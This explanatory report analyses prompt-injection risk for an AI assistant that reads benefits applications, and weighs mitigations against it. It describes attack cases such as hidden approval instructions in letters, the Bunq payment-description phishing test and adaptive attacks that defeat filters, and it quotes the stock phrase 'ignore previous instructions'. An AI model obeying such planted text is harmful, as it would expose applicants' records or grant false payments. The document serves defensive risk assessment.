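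Web developers once had a similar problem with databases. In an *SQL injection*, an attacker types a database command into a box meant for a surname. A badly built website pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs both. Developers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the surname to the database separately, so the database can never run it as a command. These attacks became rare after a decade of leaks.

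The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned against expecting prompt injection to be fixed the way SQL injection was. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by the NCSC's David C, explains that a language model has no separate channel for data. The benefits office's instruction ("assess this application") and the applicant's letter reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what should come next. If the letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, nothing in the model's design guarantees that it will treat the sentence as part of the letter. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, one of which contains hidden text telling the system to approve the candidate. The benefits office's system handles letters in the same way, and its assessments affect who receives money.

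David C compares a language model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special permissions that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. Although developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so organisations can reduce the risk but should expect some to remain.

David C hedges this prediction about a young technology, writing that prompt injection "may never" go away as SQL injection did. Developers can make attacks harder by training models to prioritize the real instructions or by marking which text is data, but neither method creates the separation between instructions and data that made the database fix complete. Researchers were still finding successful attacks well after the December 2025 warning. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four teams broke AI agents (models that can take actions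 through other software) in four different ways within ten days in July 2026.

Benefits offices have always lived with the fact that a good forgery can fool a caseworker, but attacks on an AI assistant differ in two ways. A caseworker who found the sentence "approve this application" in an applicant's letter would become suspicious, whereas a model might follow the instruction. Caseworkers also differ from one another, so a trick that works on one may fail on the next, but a text that works on the assistant today will probably work tomorrow, in every application that contains it.

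David C advises that if an attacker can steer the model, the office should judge the impact by the worst the attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An office that would never let an applicant search its records should therefore question using a model that an applicant's letter could steer into searching them.

### Why the ordinary failure rate misleads

Suppose one unusual payslip layout always makes the assistant misread the income, and one honest application in 100,000 uses it. The office would see about two such misreadings a year. A test on 5,000 past applications would have a 5% chance of including one, so the office would probably never learn of the fault. A fraudster who discovered the layout could use it in every application. The failure rate would then be 100% for the fraudster and 0.001% for everybody else.

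Persistence has a similar effect. If an attack works once in 100 tries, someone who makes 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The office might notice 99 strange letters, but if the assistant runs on a language model that anyone can rent, the attacker can do much of the testing privately and send the office only the version that worked.

Caseworkers would also catch a smaller share of the assistant's misreadings under attack than in ordinary use. If they catch nine out of ten ordinary misreadings, multiplying the attack success rate by one tenth would underestimate the risk from attacks. Many ordinary misreadings are obvious, like an income of 19,000 on a part-time payslip, but attackers choose errors that a caseworker can't see, such as those caused by white type on a white page. Ordinary errors also help some applicants and hurt others, whereas an attacker's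 errors all favour the attacker.

Finally, attackers respond to results, unlike accidental causes of error such as blurred photographs. Suppose that preparing a false application costs a fraudster 50 in time and materials and that a success brings in 500 (both figures invented). At a success rate of 20%, each attempt brings in 100 on average, which is more than it costs. At 5%, it brings in 25 and loses money. Cutting the success rate by three quarters could therefore stop these attacks altogether, at least from people who weigh the cost against the return. But if new software reduced the cost of an attempt from 50 to 10, attacks would be profitable again at 5%, even though the assistant had not changed.

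### Attempts, success and harm

A simple formula keeps these influences apart:

expected harm = attempts × success rate × harm per success

The second term is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose, using invented figures, that the benefits office expects 200 attempts a year to extract records through prompt injection. If 20% succeed before the office adds any new mitigations, and each success exposes 500 records, the office should expect 40 successful attacks and 20,000 exposed records a year.

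| Invented case | Attempts a year | Success rate | Records per success | Records exposed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 200 | 20% | 500 | 20,000 |
| Attempts rise a hundredfold | 20,000 | 20% | 500 | 2,000,000 |
| Rare but large breach | 200 | 0.2% | 50,000 | 20,000 |

In the second case, the assistant's accuracy and its 20% attack success rate are unchanged, but the harm is a hundred times greater because more people are attempting attacks. An assessor who reported only the success rate would miss this increase.

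The figure of two million needs qualifying. If each attempt used up one application, 20,000 attempts would be a tenth of everything the office receives, and staff would surely notice. The attackers would also open some records more than once, so fewer people would be affected than there were exposures. But staff would have to notice quickly, because at that pace the assistant would expose about 5,500 records a day, and the office would pass its original yearly total within four days.

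The third case has the same expected harm as the first, but instead of 40 leaks a year, the office would have about a one-in-three chance of having any leak that year. The office might survive 40 small leaks and learn from the early ones, but it could not survive one leak of 50,000 records. The formula gives only an average, so an assessor should write down the three inputs as well as the product.

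### Where the numbers come from

A threat model supplies the inputs. For critical infrastructure such as power grids, researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, consider opportunists, insiders, criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and groups that states sponsor. A benefits office would draw up a more domestic list. With invented judgements, it might begin like this:

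| Attacker | Wants | Access | Can spend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with too high an income | One payment | Their own documents | A few evenings |
| Fraud group | Many payments | Documents in many names, and a rented model to practise on | Months, if it pays |
| Data thief | Records to sell | The same upload page as any applicant | Up to what the records will fetch |
| Violent ex-partner | One address | Their own documents, or a friend in the office | Almost anything |
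| Dishonest caseworker | Files on people they know | The assistant itself | Very little |

Each row needs its own calculation because the harms are in different units. The figure of 500 records per success applies to the data thief. For the fraud group, the office would count the money lost, then check which families waited longer as a result. The ex-partner may make three attempts in a year and expose a single record, but that record might lead to someone's death. If the office measured all harm in records, it would rank this attacker last, because one record is tiny next to a total of 20,000.

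As with ordinary misreadings, only the extra risk counts against the assistant. A forged payslip that would also have fooled a caseworker adds no risk, but hidden instructions do, because they don't affect a human reader. The model should also include conventional break-ins, such as a thief using a caseworker's stolen password, which don't require prompt injection. The National Academies observe that ordinary weaknesses in software and networks often outweigh attacks specific to AI.

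The office can be more confident about some of the three inputs than others. It can work out much of the harm per success from the assistant's permissions. If the assistant could open only the applicant's own record, the 500 would fall to one. Testers can measure the success rate of the attacks they think of. The number of attempts is mostly guesswork. Past fraud figures help, but they date from before there was an assistant to attack. Organisations sometimes ask experts to fill gaps of this kind. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes studies in which experts turn AI models' scores on security tasks into risk estimates, and some in which language models stand in for the experts. These methods make the guesswork more systematic but do not eliminate it.

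Errors in the inputs also multiply. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the starting estimate of 20,000 records could be anything from about 740 to 540,000. All three are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction, so if the errors were independent, the likely range would shrink to about 3,000 to 134,000. But they are probably not independent, because a method that succeeds more often will also attract more attempts. The office can't tell from a range that wide whether to expect 15,000 records or 25,000. It can still see which input matters most, and that it should not base its case on attempts staying at 200.

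### What attackers have done so far

Several events of 2026 suggest that the number of attempted attacks can rise quickly. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on an unskilled attacker who breached 14 companies by leaving most of the work to AI agents. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a larger case, in which a single operator used AI agents to launch more than 100 attacks, got into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. If every attack had a different target, at most 27% succeeded, and each success yielded about 22,000 records on average. One person could hardly have run so many attacks by hand. Thapa and colleagues conclude that AI lowers attackers' costs, allows more people to attack and leaves defenders less time to respond. They also criticise threat models that only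 list types of attacker, because they overlook how AI changes what each type can do. The fraudster with "a few evenings" in the benefits office's table could do much more in that time than three years ago.

In both of those cases the attackers used AI against organisations, so neither is evidence about how often attacks on an assistant like the benefits office's succeed. The nearest example is from Bunq, a Dutch online bank with more than 20 million customers and an AI assistant in its app. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) found that they could send a customer €0.02 with instructions in the payment description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could show the customer a convincing phishing message, one designed to trick people into giving away information or money. This was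 a test, and no customer lost anything. Their company, Blue41, sells protection for AI agents and so has an interest in such findings, but the price of the attack is still informative, because an attacker with a list of 10,000 account numbers could have tried them all for €200.

Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near misses, and found that most of the recorded attacks on AI systems took place in tests like this and hurt nobody. The attacks outside tests were often jailbreaks, for example to get help writing malware. The database can miss attacks because it relies on news reports, which favour striking stories. A benefits office whose assistant had leaked records might not know it, let alone tell a journalist, so the findings don't show that attacks are rare. The review also dates from October 2025. *Cybercriminals Turn to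 Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for planting instructions where AI agents would read them. With such tools, new attackers don't have to invent their own methods, so the office has more reason to worry about a rise in attempts than the incident record alone would give it.

### What experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks worldwide. They used the *Delphi method*, in which participants give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their estimates. One of the risks was attacks on AI systems and the weaknesses that allow them. Even if governments and companies took sensible, affordable precautions, the experts gave each risk a more than 5% chance of causing a catastrophe,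 such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, by 2030.

An office can't put that 5% into its own assessment, because the figure refers to worldwide disasters and the researchers describe their figures as expert belief, not real-world frequencies. They add that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do.

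The experts' written reasons are more useful. One expected the opportunities for attack to grow faster than the defences, and thought that good precautions would make the worst incidents rarer but leave serious ones common. Another argued, much as David C does, that models process every prompt the same way, whoever wrote it. A third objected to blaming the model at all, arguing that the weakness lies in the system a deployer builds around it and that the deployer is responsible for that weakness. This argument fits the benefits office well, because each successful attack there reaches 500 records through a permission that the office granted.

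The office can also describe its estimates using the severity scale in Saeri and colleagues' survey, which classes a privacy breach as minor if it affects up to 1,000 people, substantial up to a million and severe beyond that. A single successful attack on the office, exposing 500 records, would be minor. A year of such attacks, exposing 20,000 records, would be substantial, and the hundredfold case would be severe if it affected more than a million different people. The Australian matrix would not show these differences. In the office's earlier assessment, the exposure of a large part of its records was unlikely and severe, which gave a high rating. If attackers made the same event almost certain, the rating would still be high. The risk owner therefore needs to see the estimated number of attempts next to the rating, and the reasons for believing that estimate.

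## Which mitigations are expected against attacks, and what each can do

The benefits office starts from an estimate of 20,000 exposed records a year, based on 200 attempts, a 20% success rate and 500 records per success. It can lower that total by making attacks fail more often or by reducing the number of records each successful attack exposes. Official texts call for both kinds of measures, but they don't set a maximum attack success rate.

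### What the official texts ask for

The AI Act is the only one of the main texts that is law. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause a mistake, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The list does not name prompt injection, but a letter with hidden instructions is plainly an input designed to cause a mistake. A dishonest caseworker is less clearly an unauthorised outsider, because the office has authorised that person to use the assistant.

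Article 15 covers how a system is designed and developed, so the vendor is mainly responsible for complying with it. The vendor must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but not its attack success rate, so the office would have to ask for that figure. Under the dates the European Parliament and Council set in July 2026, the article won't apply to new systems of this kind until December 2027.

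ETSI, one of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, has published more detailed requirements. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025) contains 13 principles that run from design to disposal, and *EN 304 223* (2025) made them a European standard that December. Developers and operators must design systems to withstand adversarial attacks, and may grant an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems. Developers must also manage the risk from unused functions, such as a model's ability to process images when the task involves only text. According to the standard, a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls.

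ETSI's requirements use the word "shall", but they bind only organisations that choose to follow the standard or are required to by contract or law. They are based on the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which is voluntary. The benefits office could make them binding on its vendor by writing them into the contract.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* gives the most practical advice. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it in May 2026. It covers AI agents, including the assistant, which looks up records by itself, but it recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks.

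| Text | Status | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Law, for new systems like the office's from 2 December 2027 | Resilience appropriate to the risk, with measures against five kinds of attack or flaw |
| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Voluntary, unless a contract or law requires them | Design to withstand attacks, only necessary permissions, regular threat modelling |
| Guidance of the six agencies | Advice | Least privilege, isolation, layered defences, input checks, human approval of costly actions, rollback |

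An office could follow all three and still not know how many of the 20,000 records it had protected. The number depends on how each measure works and what an attacker can do to counter it.

### Training the model on attacks

In *adversarial training*, a developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the right response. For a model that reads payslips, the developer takes a payslip with a known income and searches for the small change to the image that makes the model's reading most wrong. The developer then trains the model to read the altered image correctly, and repeats this for many payslips and many rounds, because fixing one weak spot can open another. In symbols, the developer looks for the model settings θ that minimise

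average over examples of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is the image, y is the correct reading, δ is the attacker's change and ε is the largest change considered. The loss measures how wrong the model is. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's search, and the minimisation outside them is the developer's training. For prompt injection, the developer trains the model on letters with planted instructions and rewards it for ignoring those instructions.

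Training like this helps against attacks that resemble the practice attacks. It doesn't guarantee protection against changes larger than ε or tricks the developer never tried. It also doesn't find backdoors, because the developer would have to guess the trigger. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) classes it among the heuristic defences, which give some protection without a guarantee, and notes that defending against altered images remains an unsolved problem after more than a decade of research.

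Searching for attacks makes training much slower, and the resulting model is often a little less accurate on ordinary images. An office that rents its model can't do this training itself, but it can ask the vendor which attacks the training included and how much it reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

### A guarantee with a radius

*Certified robustness* does come with a guarantee: a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular input. The size is called the radius. One common method, randomised smoothing, could work like this for a model that decides whether a payslip shows an income above the limit:

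1. The software makes many copies of the image and adds random noise to each. The number σ sets the strength of the noise.
2. The model classifies every noisy copy.
3. The software returns the most common answer.

If a share p of all possible noisy copies would give that answer, and p is more than half, then no change smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

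The guarantee covers changes within a radius of 0.58, where black counts as 0, white counts as 1, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every dot. An attacker who darkens 20 dots by 0.1 each makes a change of 0.45, which is inside the radius and can't succeed. If the attacker darkens the same dots by 0.2 each, the change is 0.89 and the guarantee no longer applies. Erasing the "1" from 1,900 might turn 100 black dots white, a change of 10. No sensible guarantee would cover that, because the payslip would then really show 900.

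The guarantee is only that the answer stays the same, so if the model misreads the original payslip, the guarantee applies to the wrong answer. The software also must estimate p from a sample, which leaves a small chance that the stated radius is wrong. Stronger noise can extend the radius but makes payslips harder to read. With 1,000 noisy copies per application, the office would need 200 million model runs a year.

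This kind of proof is of little use against prompt injection. A hidden sentence changes far more of the page than the radius allows, and measuring distance in words doesn't help much, because one word, "not", can reverse a letter's meaning. The office might use certification for a narrow component that reads figures from images, but not for the whole assistant.

### Filters before and after the model

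Some attacks can be stopped before they reach the model. If the office converts every upload into a picture of the page and extracts the text from that, a sentence in white type on white paper disappears, because the software reads only what a caseworker could see. Pale grey type might still get through, and so would the altered dots on a payslip.

A *classifier* is a second model that looks for signs of attack. An input classifier scores each document before the assistant reads it, and the office's software holds back any document that scores above a chosen threshold. An output classifier does the same for the assistant's proposed actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues say that classifiers make attacks harder, because the attacker has to fool two systems, but can't prevent every attack. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases,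 since there are endless ways to reword "ignore previous instructions".

Benefits letters are hard for a classifier to screen because thousands of honest applicants will write something like "Please approve my application as soon as possible", which is also an instruction to approve. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of honest applications, it will delay about 2,000 a year. If it also catches 180 of the 200 attacks, only about one in twelve flagged applications will be an attack. Staff who spend ten minutes on each will need more than 360 hours a year, and they may check less carefully because most of the applications they see are honest. Raising the classifier's threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

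Checking actions may work better than checking letters, because the assistant has few legitimate reasons to do anything unusual. *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent as untrusted. A separate component intercepts and audits each request to use a tool. If it finds a violation, it returns feedback so the agent can correct itself once and continue the task. In the paper's experiments, this reduced the attack success rate to 0.65% and lowered usefulness by an average of 1.45%.

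At that rate, the office's 200 attempts would expose 650 records a year instead of 20,000. But the 0.65% is an average over the attacks in the experiments, and an attacker who studies a defence can do better than that. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier work in which such adaptive attacks got past twelve recent defences.

The six agencies recommend overlapping layers of defence, but the layers need to fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1% if their mistakes were independent. If both run on the same language model, a text that fools one will probably fool the other, and together they could still miss nearly 10%.

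### Teaching the model whose instructions count

Developers can also try to train the assistant to resist injected instructions. They write examples in which the office's instruction conflicts with a sentence in a document, then reward the model for following the office's instruction. The office's software can mark where each letter begins and ends, or insert special symbols throughout its text, as a cue for the model to treat the letter as data. The six agencies recommend a clear hierarchy of instructions, and David C mentions Microsoft research in which marking data made injection harder.

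These measures require few resources and rarely inconvenience honest applicants, so there is little reason to leave them out, but they depend on the model's judgement. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of defences for agents, concludes that some risk of confusion remains whenever trusted instructions and untrusted content share the same context. It also warns that studies of these defences use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so an office can't expect its own assistant to match the best reported figure.

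Ranking doesn't address manipulation that contains no instruction. A letter might include an official-sounding paragraph about how the office normally treats such cases. The model could follow the office's instructions faithfully and still give that paragraph too much weight.

### Limiting what the assistant can open

Limits on permissions work even if an attacker has completely fooled the model. The office lists the records and actions that each step of the job requires and removes the assistant's access to everything else. The check must run in the records database or other ordinary software, where no wording in a letter can affect it. When a caseworker opens an application, the software issues a temporary pass for that applicant's record. If the assistant requests another applicant's record, the database rejects the request.

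David C passes on a rule from an online discussion that a model's privileges should drop to a person's level while it processes information from that person. For example, an assistant reading an applicant's letter may open her file, because she may ask to see it herself. The six agencies add that software should check permission at every request, because an approval from the start of a session can become outdated. They also say that agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

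To compare a permission limit with detection using the invented figures, suppose detection cuts the success rate from 20% to 2%, and the permission limit cuts the yield of each successful attack from 500 records to one. The last column assumes that attackers find a way round the detector and the success rate returns to 20%.

| Mitigation | Success rate | Records per success | Records exposed a year | If the detector stops working |
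|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 500 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Detection | 2% | 500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Permission limit | 20% | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Both | 2% | 1 | 4 | 40 |

Detection reduces the harm by a factor of 10, and the limit reduces it by a factor of 500. To match the limit, a detector would have to lower the success rate to 0.04% and keep it there as attackers learned. The limit is also more dependable, because even if all 200 attempts succeeded, it would hold the total to 200 records, compared with 100,000 without it.

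The limit would probably reduce the number of attempts as well. Suppose a stolen record sells for 10 and an attempt costs 50 (both figures are invented). An attempt against the undefended assistant brings in 1,000 on average. With detection alone it brings in 100, which is still a profit. With the limit alone it brings in 2, which is less than the attempt costs, so a thief who works this out will go elsewhere.

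Detection is still useful alongside the limit. A thief can still reach the record of the one person named on the application, so a violent ex-partner could apply in a woman's name and try to get the assistant to reveal her address. For her, a reduction from 40 exposed records to 4 matters a great deal, and the office should also check identities and hide addresses that the assistant doesn't need. The limit also does nothing to stop the fraud group, which wants payments rather than records.

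The two measures also work better together. David C notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so failed requests to tools can reveal its early stages. Once the database rejects every request for a stranger's record, each rejection is a warning that honest letters will seldom trigger.

Narrow permissions make the assistant less useful to the office. An assistant that can open only one record can't notice that three applications list the same bank account, or check a partner's income in a joint claim. For each of those checks, the office could write a fixed search that returns "match" or "no match" without showing the other person's file. Vendors often grant general access instead, probably because it takes less work.

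### Keeping the letter away from the plan

A permission limit restricts what a fooled model can reach. A more ambitious approach is to design the system so that an applicant's text can't determine what the system does next. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state this principle strictly, requiring that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger any consequential action.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies this idea with two language models and a piece of ordinary software between them. A planning model sees only the trusted request and writes a short program. The ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line. Whenever a line requires reading a document, the interpreter hands the text to a reading model that has no tools. For the benefits office, the program might look like this:

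```
letter   = get_documents(application)
income   = reading_model("monthly income, as a number", letter)
record   = get_record(application.applicant)
proposal = apply_benefit_rules(income, record)
show_to_caseworker(proposal)
```

Suppose the letter contains a hidden order to fetch a neighbour's file. The planning model wrote the program before anyone opened the letter and never receives the order. The reading model does receive it and may be misled, but it can't look anything up, and the interpreter accepts only a number from it. The program has no line that fetches the neighbour's file, and the letter can't add one.

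CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it. Before the program sends anything out, the interpreter checks this information against a security policy. This matters for programs that send email, because an attacker might change the recipient's address without changing the sequence of steps.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the CaMeL defence on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks such as handling email and bookings. A system using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84%, so the defended system completed about one-twelfth fewer. If the same proportion held for benefits applications, which nobody has tested, caseworkers would handle almost 17,000 applications a year without the assistant.

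CaMeL is an example of one of six *design patterns* that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six give up some flexibility for security.

| Pattern | At the benefits office | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a caseworker's request into one of a few fixed actions and never sees the results | Almost nothing through a document, but the model can't read documents |
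| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of lookups before it opens the letter | Alter the content of the planned steps |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a number or a yes or no, which ordinary code combines | Falsify the answer for their own document |
| Dual model | One model uses tools on values it can't see, while another reads documents and has no tools | Falsify those values |
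| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Falsify values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the original request before the model writes its answer | Influence the step before the deletion |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the loss of function in each case in words instead of percentages. Their CV-screening system is probably the closest of their ten cases to the benefits office, and they apply the map-reduce and dual-model patterns to it. Map-reduce would suit the office because one applicant's letter could never affect another's application. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, isolation generally makes agents worse at combining information from several sources and makes the system more complex.

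The last column of the table points to a difficulty that these designs can't remove. The letter has to influence the decision, because the office asked for it in order to decide. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the property the office would want here *judgment integrity*. If J is the decision, q the office's question and d the document, then J(q, d) should stay the same under every change to d that is irrelevant to the task. A hidden "approve this application" should therefore have no effect, while "My hours were cut in March" should have one because it is relevant, even though it may be a lie. Telling relevant changes from irrelevant ones requires the same judgement that the attacker is trying to corrupt.

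The office can reduce the problem by having the reading model return only facts, not a recommendation. Ordinary code then applies the benefit rules. An attacker would have to falsify a particular fact, such as the monthly income, which a caseworker can check against the payslip. But a handwritten letter about an unusual family situation can't be reduced to a few numbers. If caseworkers have to handle all such letters without the model's help, people with the most complicated circumstances may wait longest.

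Developers also have to maintain the separation after building it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds that developers can easily make mistakes at the boundaries of systems that track trusted and untrusted data, and that deliberate exceptions are hard to audit. At the benefits office, a developer might let the reading model pass a free-text summary to the planning model for difficult cases, which would let attackers reach the planning model by writing difficult cases.

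### Asking a person, and undoing mistakes

The six agencies recommend human approval for actions that could have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. The software pauses, shows someone the agent's proposed action, and continues only if that person approves. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

Caseworkers at the office already confirm every decision, 800 each working day. If the assistant also asked permission before each of three lookups per application, they would have another 2,400 requests a day to answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions, so the extra requests could make the process less safe. It would be better for the assistant to ask only when it needs to open a second person's record. If 2% of applications require this, staff would get 16 requests a day, which is few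 enough to read properly.

The design of the request also affects how carefully people check it. If it only says "Approve income of 900?", they may click without checking. An enlarged picture of the payslip beside the figure encourages them to compare the two. Even an attentive person can't catch everything. For example, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe data smuggled out in characters that don't appear on the screen.

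*Rollback* means returning a system to an earlier version that worked. It stops further damage but doesn't repair what has already happened. If the office discovers that an attack has affected decisions since March, it also needs logs that show which ones, and the agencies advise denying agents write access to those logs. The office can then reopen wrongful refusals and try to recover false payments, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address, which is one more reason to limit the assistant's access to records beforehand.

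### Weaknesses that developers leave in place

Every safeguard has drawbacks, so developers sometimes decide against one. In *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found examples among applications that use "System One" models, which are fast models that return a choice or a score with a probability instead of free text. Developers often use them to decide whether software may take an action. The benefits office could use such a model as its classifier.

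The researchers collected 1,359 security weaknesses from 523 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers had started work on 1,089 of them, with these results:

| Result of the developers' work | Weaknesses |
|---|---|
| Blocked the reported attack | 755 |
| Blocked it only if the user configures the software correctly | 136 |
| Left the weakness exploitable | 198 |

In some of the 198 cases, the developers knew about the flaw. One application inspected and approved a script before running it, which left time for another process to swap in different code. Requiring manual approval would have prevented this, but the developer refused because it would have blocked users who run scripts unattended. In another case, a security check could treat the model's confidence that a claim was *unsupported* as evidence for the claim. The developer left that logic unchanged for the time being,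 fearing that a stricter check would reject an unknown number of valid claims.

Li and colleagues don't count how many of the 198 were deliberate. The applications they collected were also very new, since the first System One model came out in September 2026 and they stopped collecting in late November. An established vendor may be more careful, but it will face the same pressure, because a filter that delays 2,000 honest applicants produces complaints every week, while an attack that a looser filter lets through may go unnoticed.

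The same pressure affects what happens when a safeguard fails. Li and colleagues found 78 weaknesses of a type they call "fail-open", in which software carries on as if a check had succeeded. In one case, the model's provider rejected a request for a judgement, and the application then approved a file deletion. If the benefits office's classifier stops working, the letters can either wait or go through unchecked. The agencies recommend that systems stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, which creates a queue. The office should decide before launch which it will do, and have enough staff to keep any wait bearable, or somebody will switch the check off.

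Leaving a weakness in place can be the right decision if the fix would hurt a larger number of honest applicants than the attack would. But a programmer at the vendor has no authority to accept the residual risk for the office. ETSI's standard requires developers to tell operators about threats they can't resolve. The office's contract should extend that duty to weaknesses the vendor has chosen not to resolve, and require evidence of any fix the vendor claims to have made. Li and colleagues found 43 reports that were closed after a reply but without a verified fix.

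## Testing and validation under ordinary conditions

The benefits office has to test for itself how the assistant behaves in ordinary use, with every filter and permission limit switched on and a weekend's applications waiting. A vendor can prove that it has fixed a weakness without knowing this. The office should begin with honest applicants, who send nearly all of the 200,000 applications, and test attacks separately.

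### Meeting the specification and serving people

*Verification* means checking that a system meets its specification. If the contract requires the assistant to read 99% of typed payslips correctly, testers can verify that with a set of payslips and the right answers. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), validation also requires knowing the use, the context and the organisation's own requirements. The vendor can therefore do most of the verification, but the office has to do the validation itself.

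An assistant that passed all that verification could still give reasons so convincing that caseworkers stopped opening the file. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that safety engineers look for harm a system may do even when it meets its specification. Khlaaf recommends describing the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system should work properly, before assessing its risks. For the office, that description would cover languages, kinds of document, image quality and the number of files a caseworker handles in an hour. Applications outside the domain would go to a caseworker without a proposal from the assistant, and the test results would apply only to applications within it.

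### Turning harms into pass marks

The Digital Transformation Agency wants acceptance criteria to be specific, objective and verifiable, and to define when an agency has a potential harm under control. "The assistant should be accurate" doesn't do that. The office can instead take the harms from its impact analysis and write a measurable condition for each. With invented thresholds, some of the list might look like this:

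| Harm | Acceptance criterion | Where the office tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Fewer than under present practice, by more than chance would easily explain | Pilot |
| One recurring misreading | No common document layout on which the assistant misreads income more than 1% of the time | Past applications |
| Longer waits for people with handwritten or second-language papers | Median wait at most one day longer than for other applicants | Pilot |
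| More wrongful proposals of refusal for one ethnic group | No group's rate more than a quarter above the overall rate | Past applications |
| Disclosure of a stranger's file | No request for a stranger's record in 20,000 applications | Silent run beside caseworkers |

Meeting the last criterion would not show that the true rate is zero. When testers see no events in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper limit at 95% confidence). So even if 20,000 applications produced no such requests, there could still be 30 a year. The permission limit should block these requests, so the office counts requests rather than disclosures.

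The first criterion depends on knowing how well the office does now. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,200 applications a year, or 0.6%, and expects to wrongly refuse 800, or 0.4%, with the assistant (both figures are invented). Appeals would undercount these refusals, so experienced staff would have to take a random sample of past applications and decide the refused ones again without seeing the original reasons. A sample of 20,000 would contain about 120 wrongful refusals, and chance alone could put the estimate anywhere from roughly 0.5% to 0.7%. This review is tedious and delays the project, but without it an office that measured 0.5% with the assistant could not tell whether applicants were better or worse off.

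Some harms will have no criterion. For example, the office has no good way to count people who decide not to apply because a computer will read their papers. NIST's *Measure*, part of its playbook on managing AI risk, tells organisations to record which risks they will not measure and why. Without that record, a risk owner who sees five passes may assume there were only five harms.

### Choosing cases and comparing groups

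Test applications should resemble the ones the assistant will receive. A project team tends to collect complete, legible files, since those are the easiest to find and mark. A random sample from the past year would also include the advice centre's dim photographs and the applications that caseworkers had to send back twice. The office should keep the test applications from the vendor, which might otherwise tune the assistant to them.

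Random sampling gives a fair overall figure but includes too few cases from small groups to measure their results well. If 5% of applicants send papers in a second language, a sample of 2,000 will include about 100 of them. An assistant that misread 3% of their incomes would make about three mistakes, which is too few to distinguish from the one or two that might occur by chance in another group. The office can draw another 1,000 applications from that group alone, report its results separately, and give the group its true 5% weight in the overall figure.

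NIST recommends breaking results down by characteristics such as ethnicity, age, disability and region. The office may not hold data on ethnicity, or may not have the right to use it for this purpose. The Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to check both before they choose a fairness measure, and suggests testing with diverse users and expert review where the data are insufficient. Those methods can reveal a problem, but they can't show that a gap between groups is small.

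### A silent run beside the caseworkers

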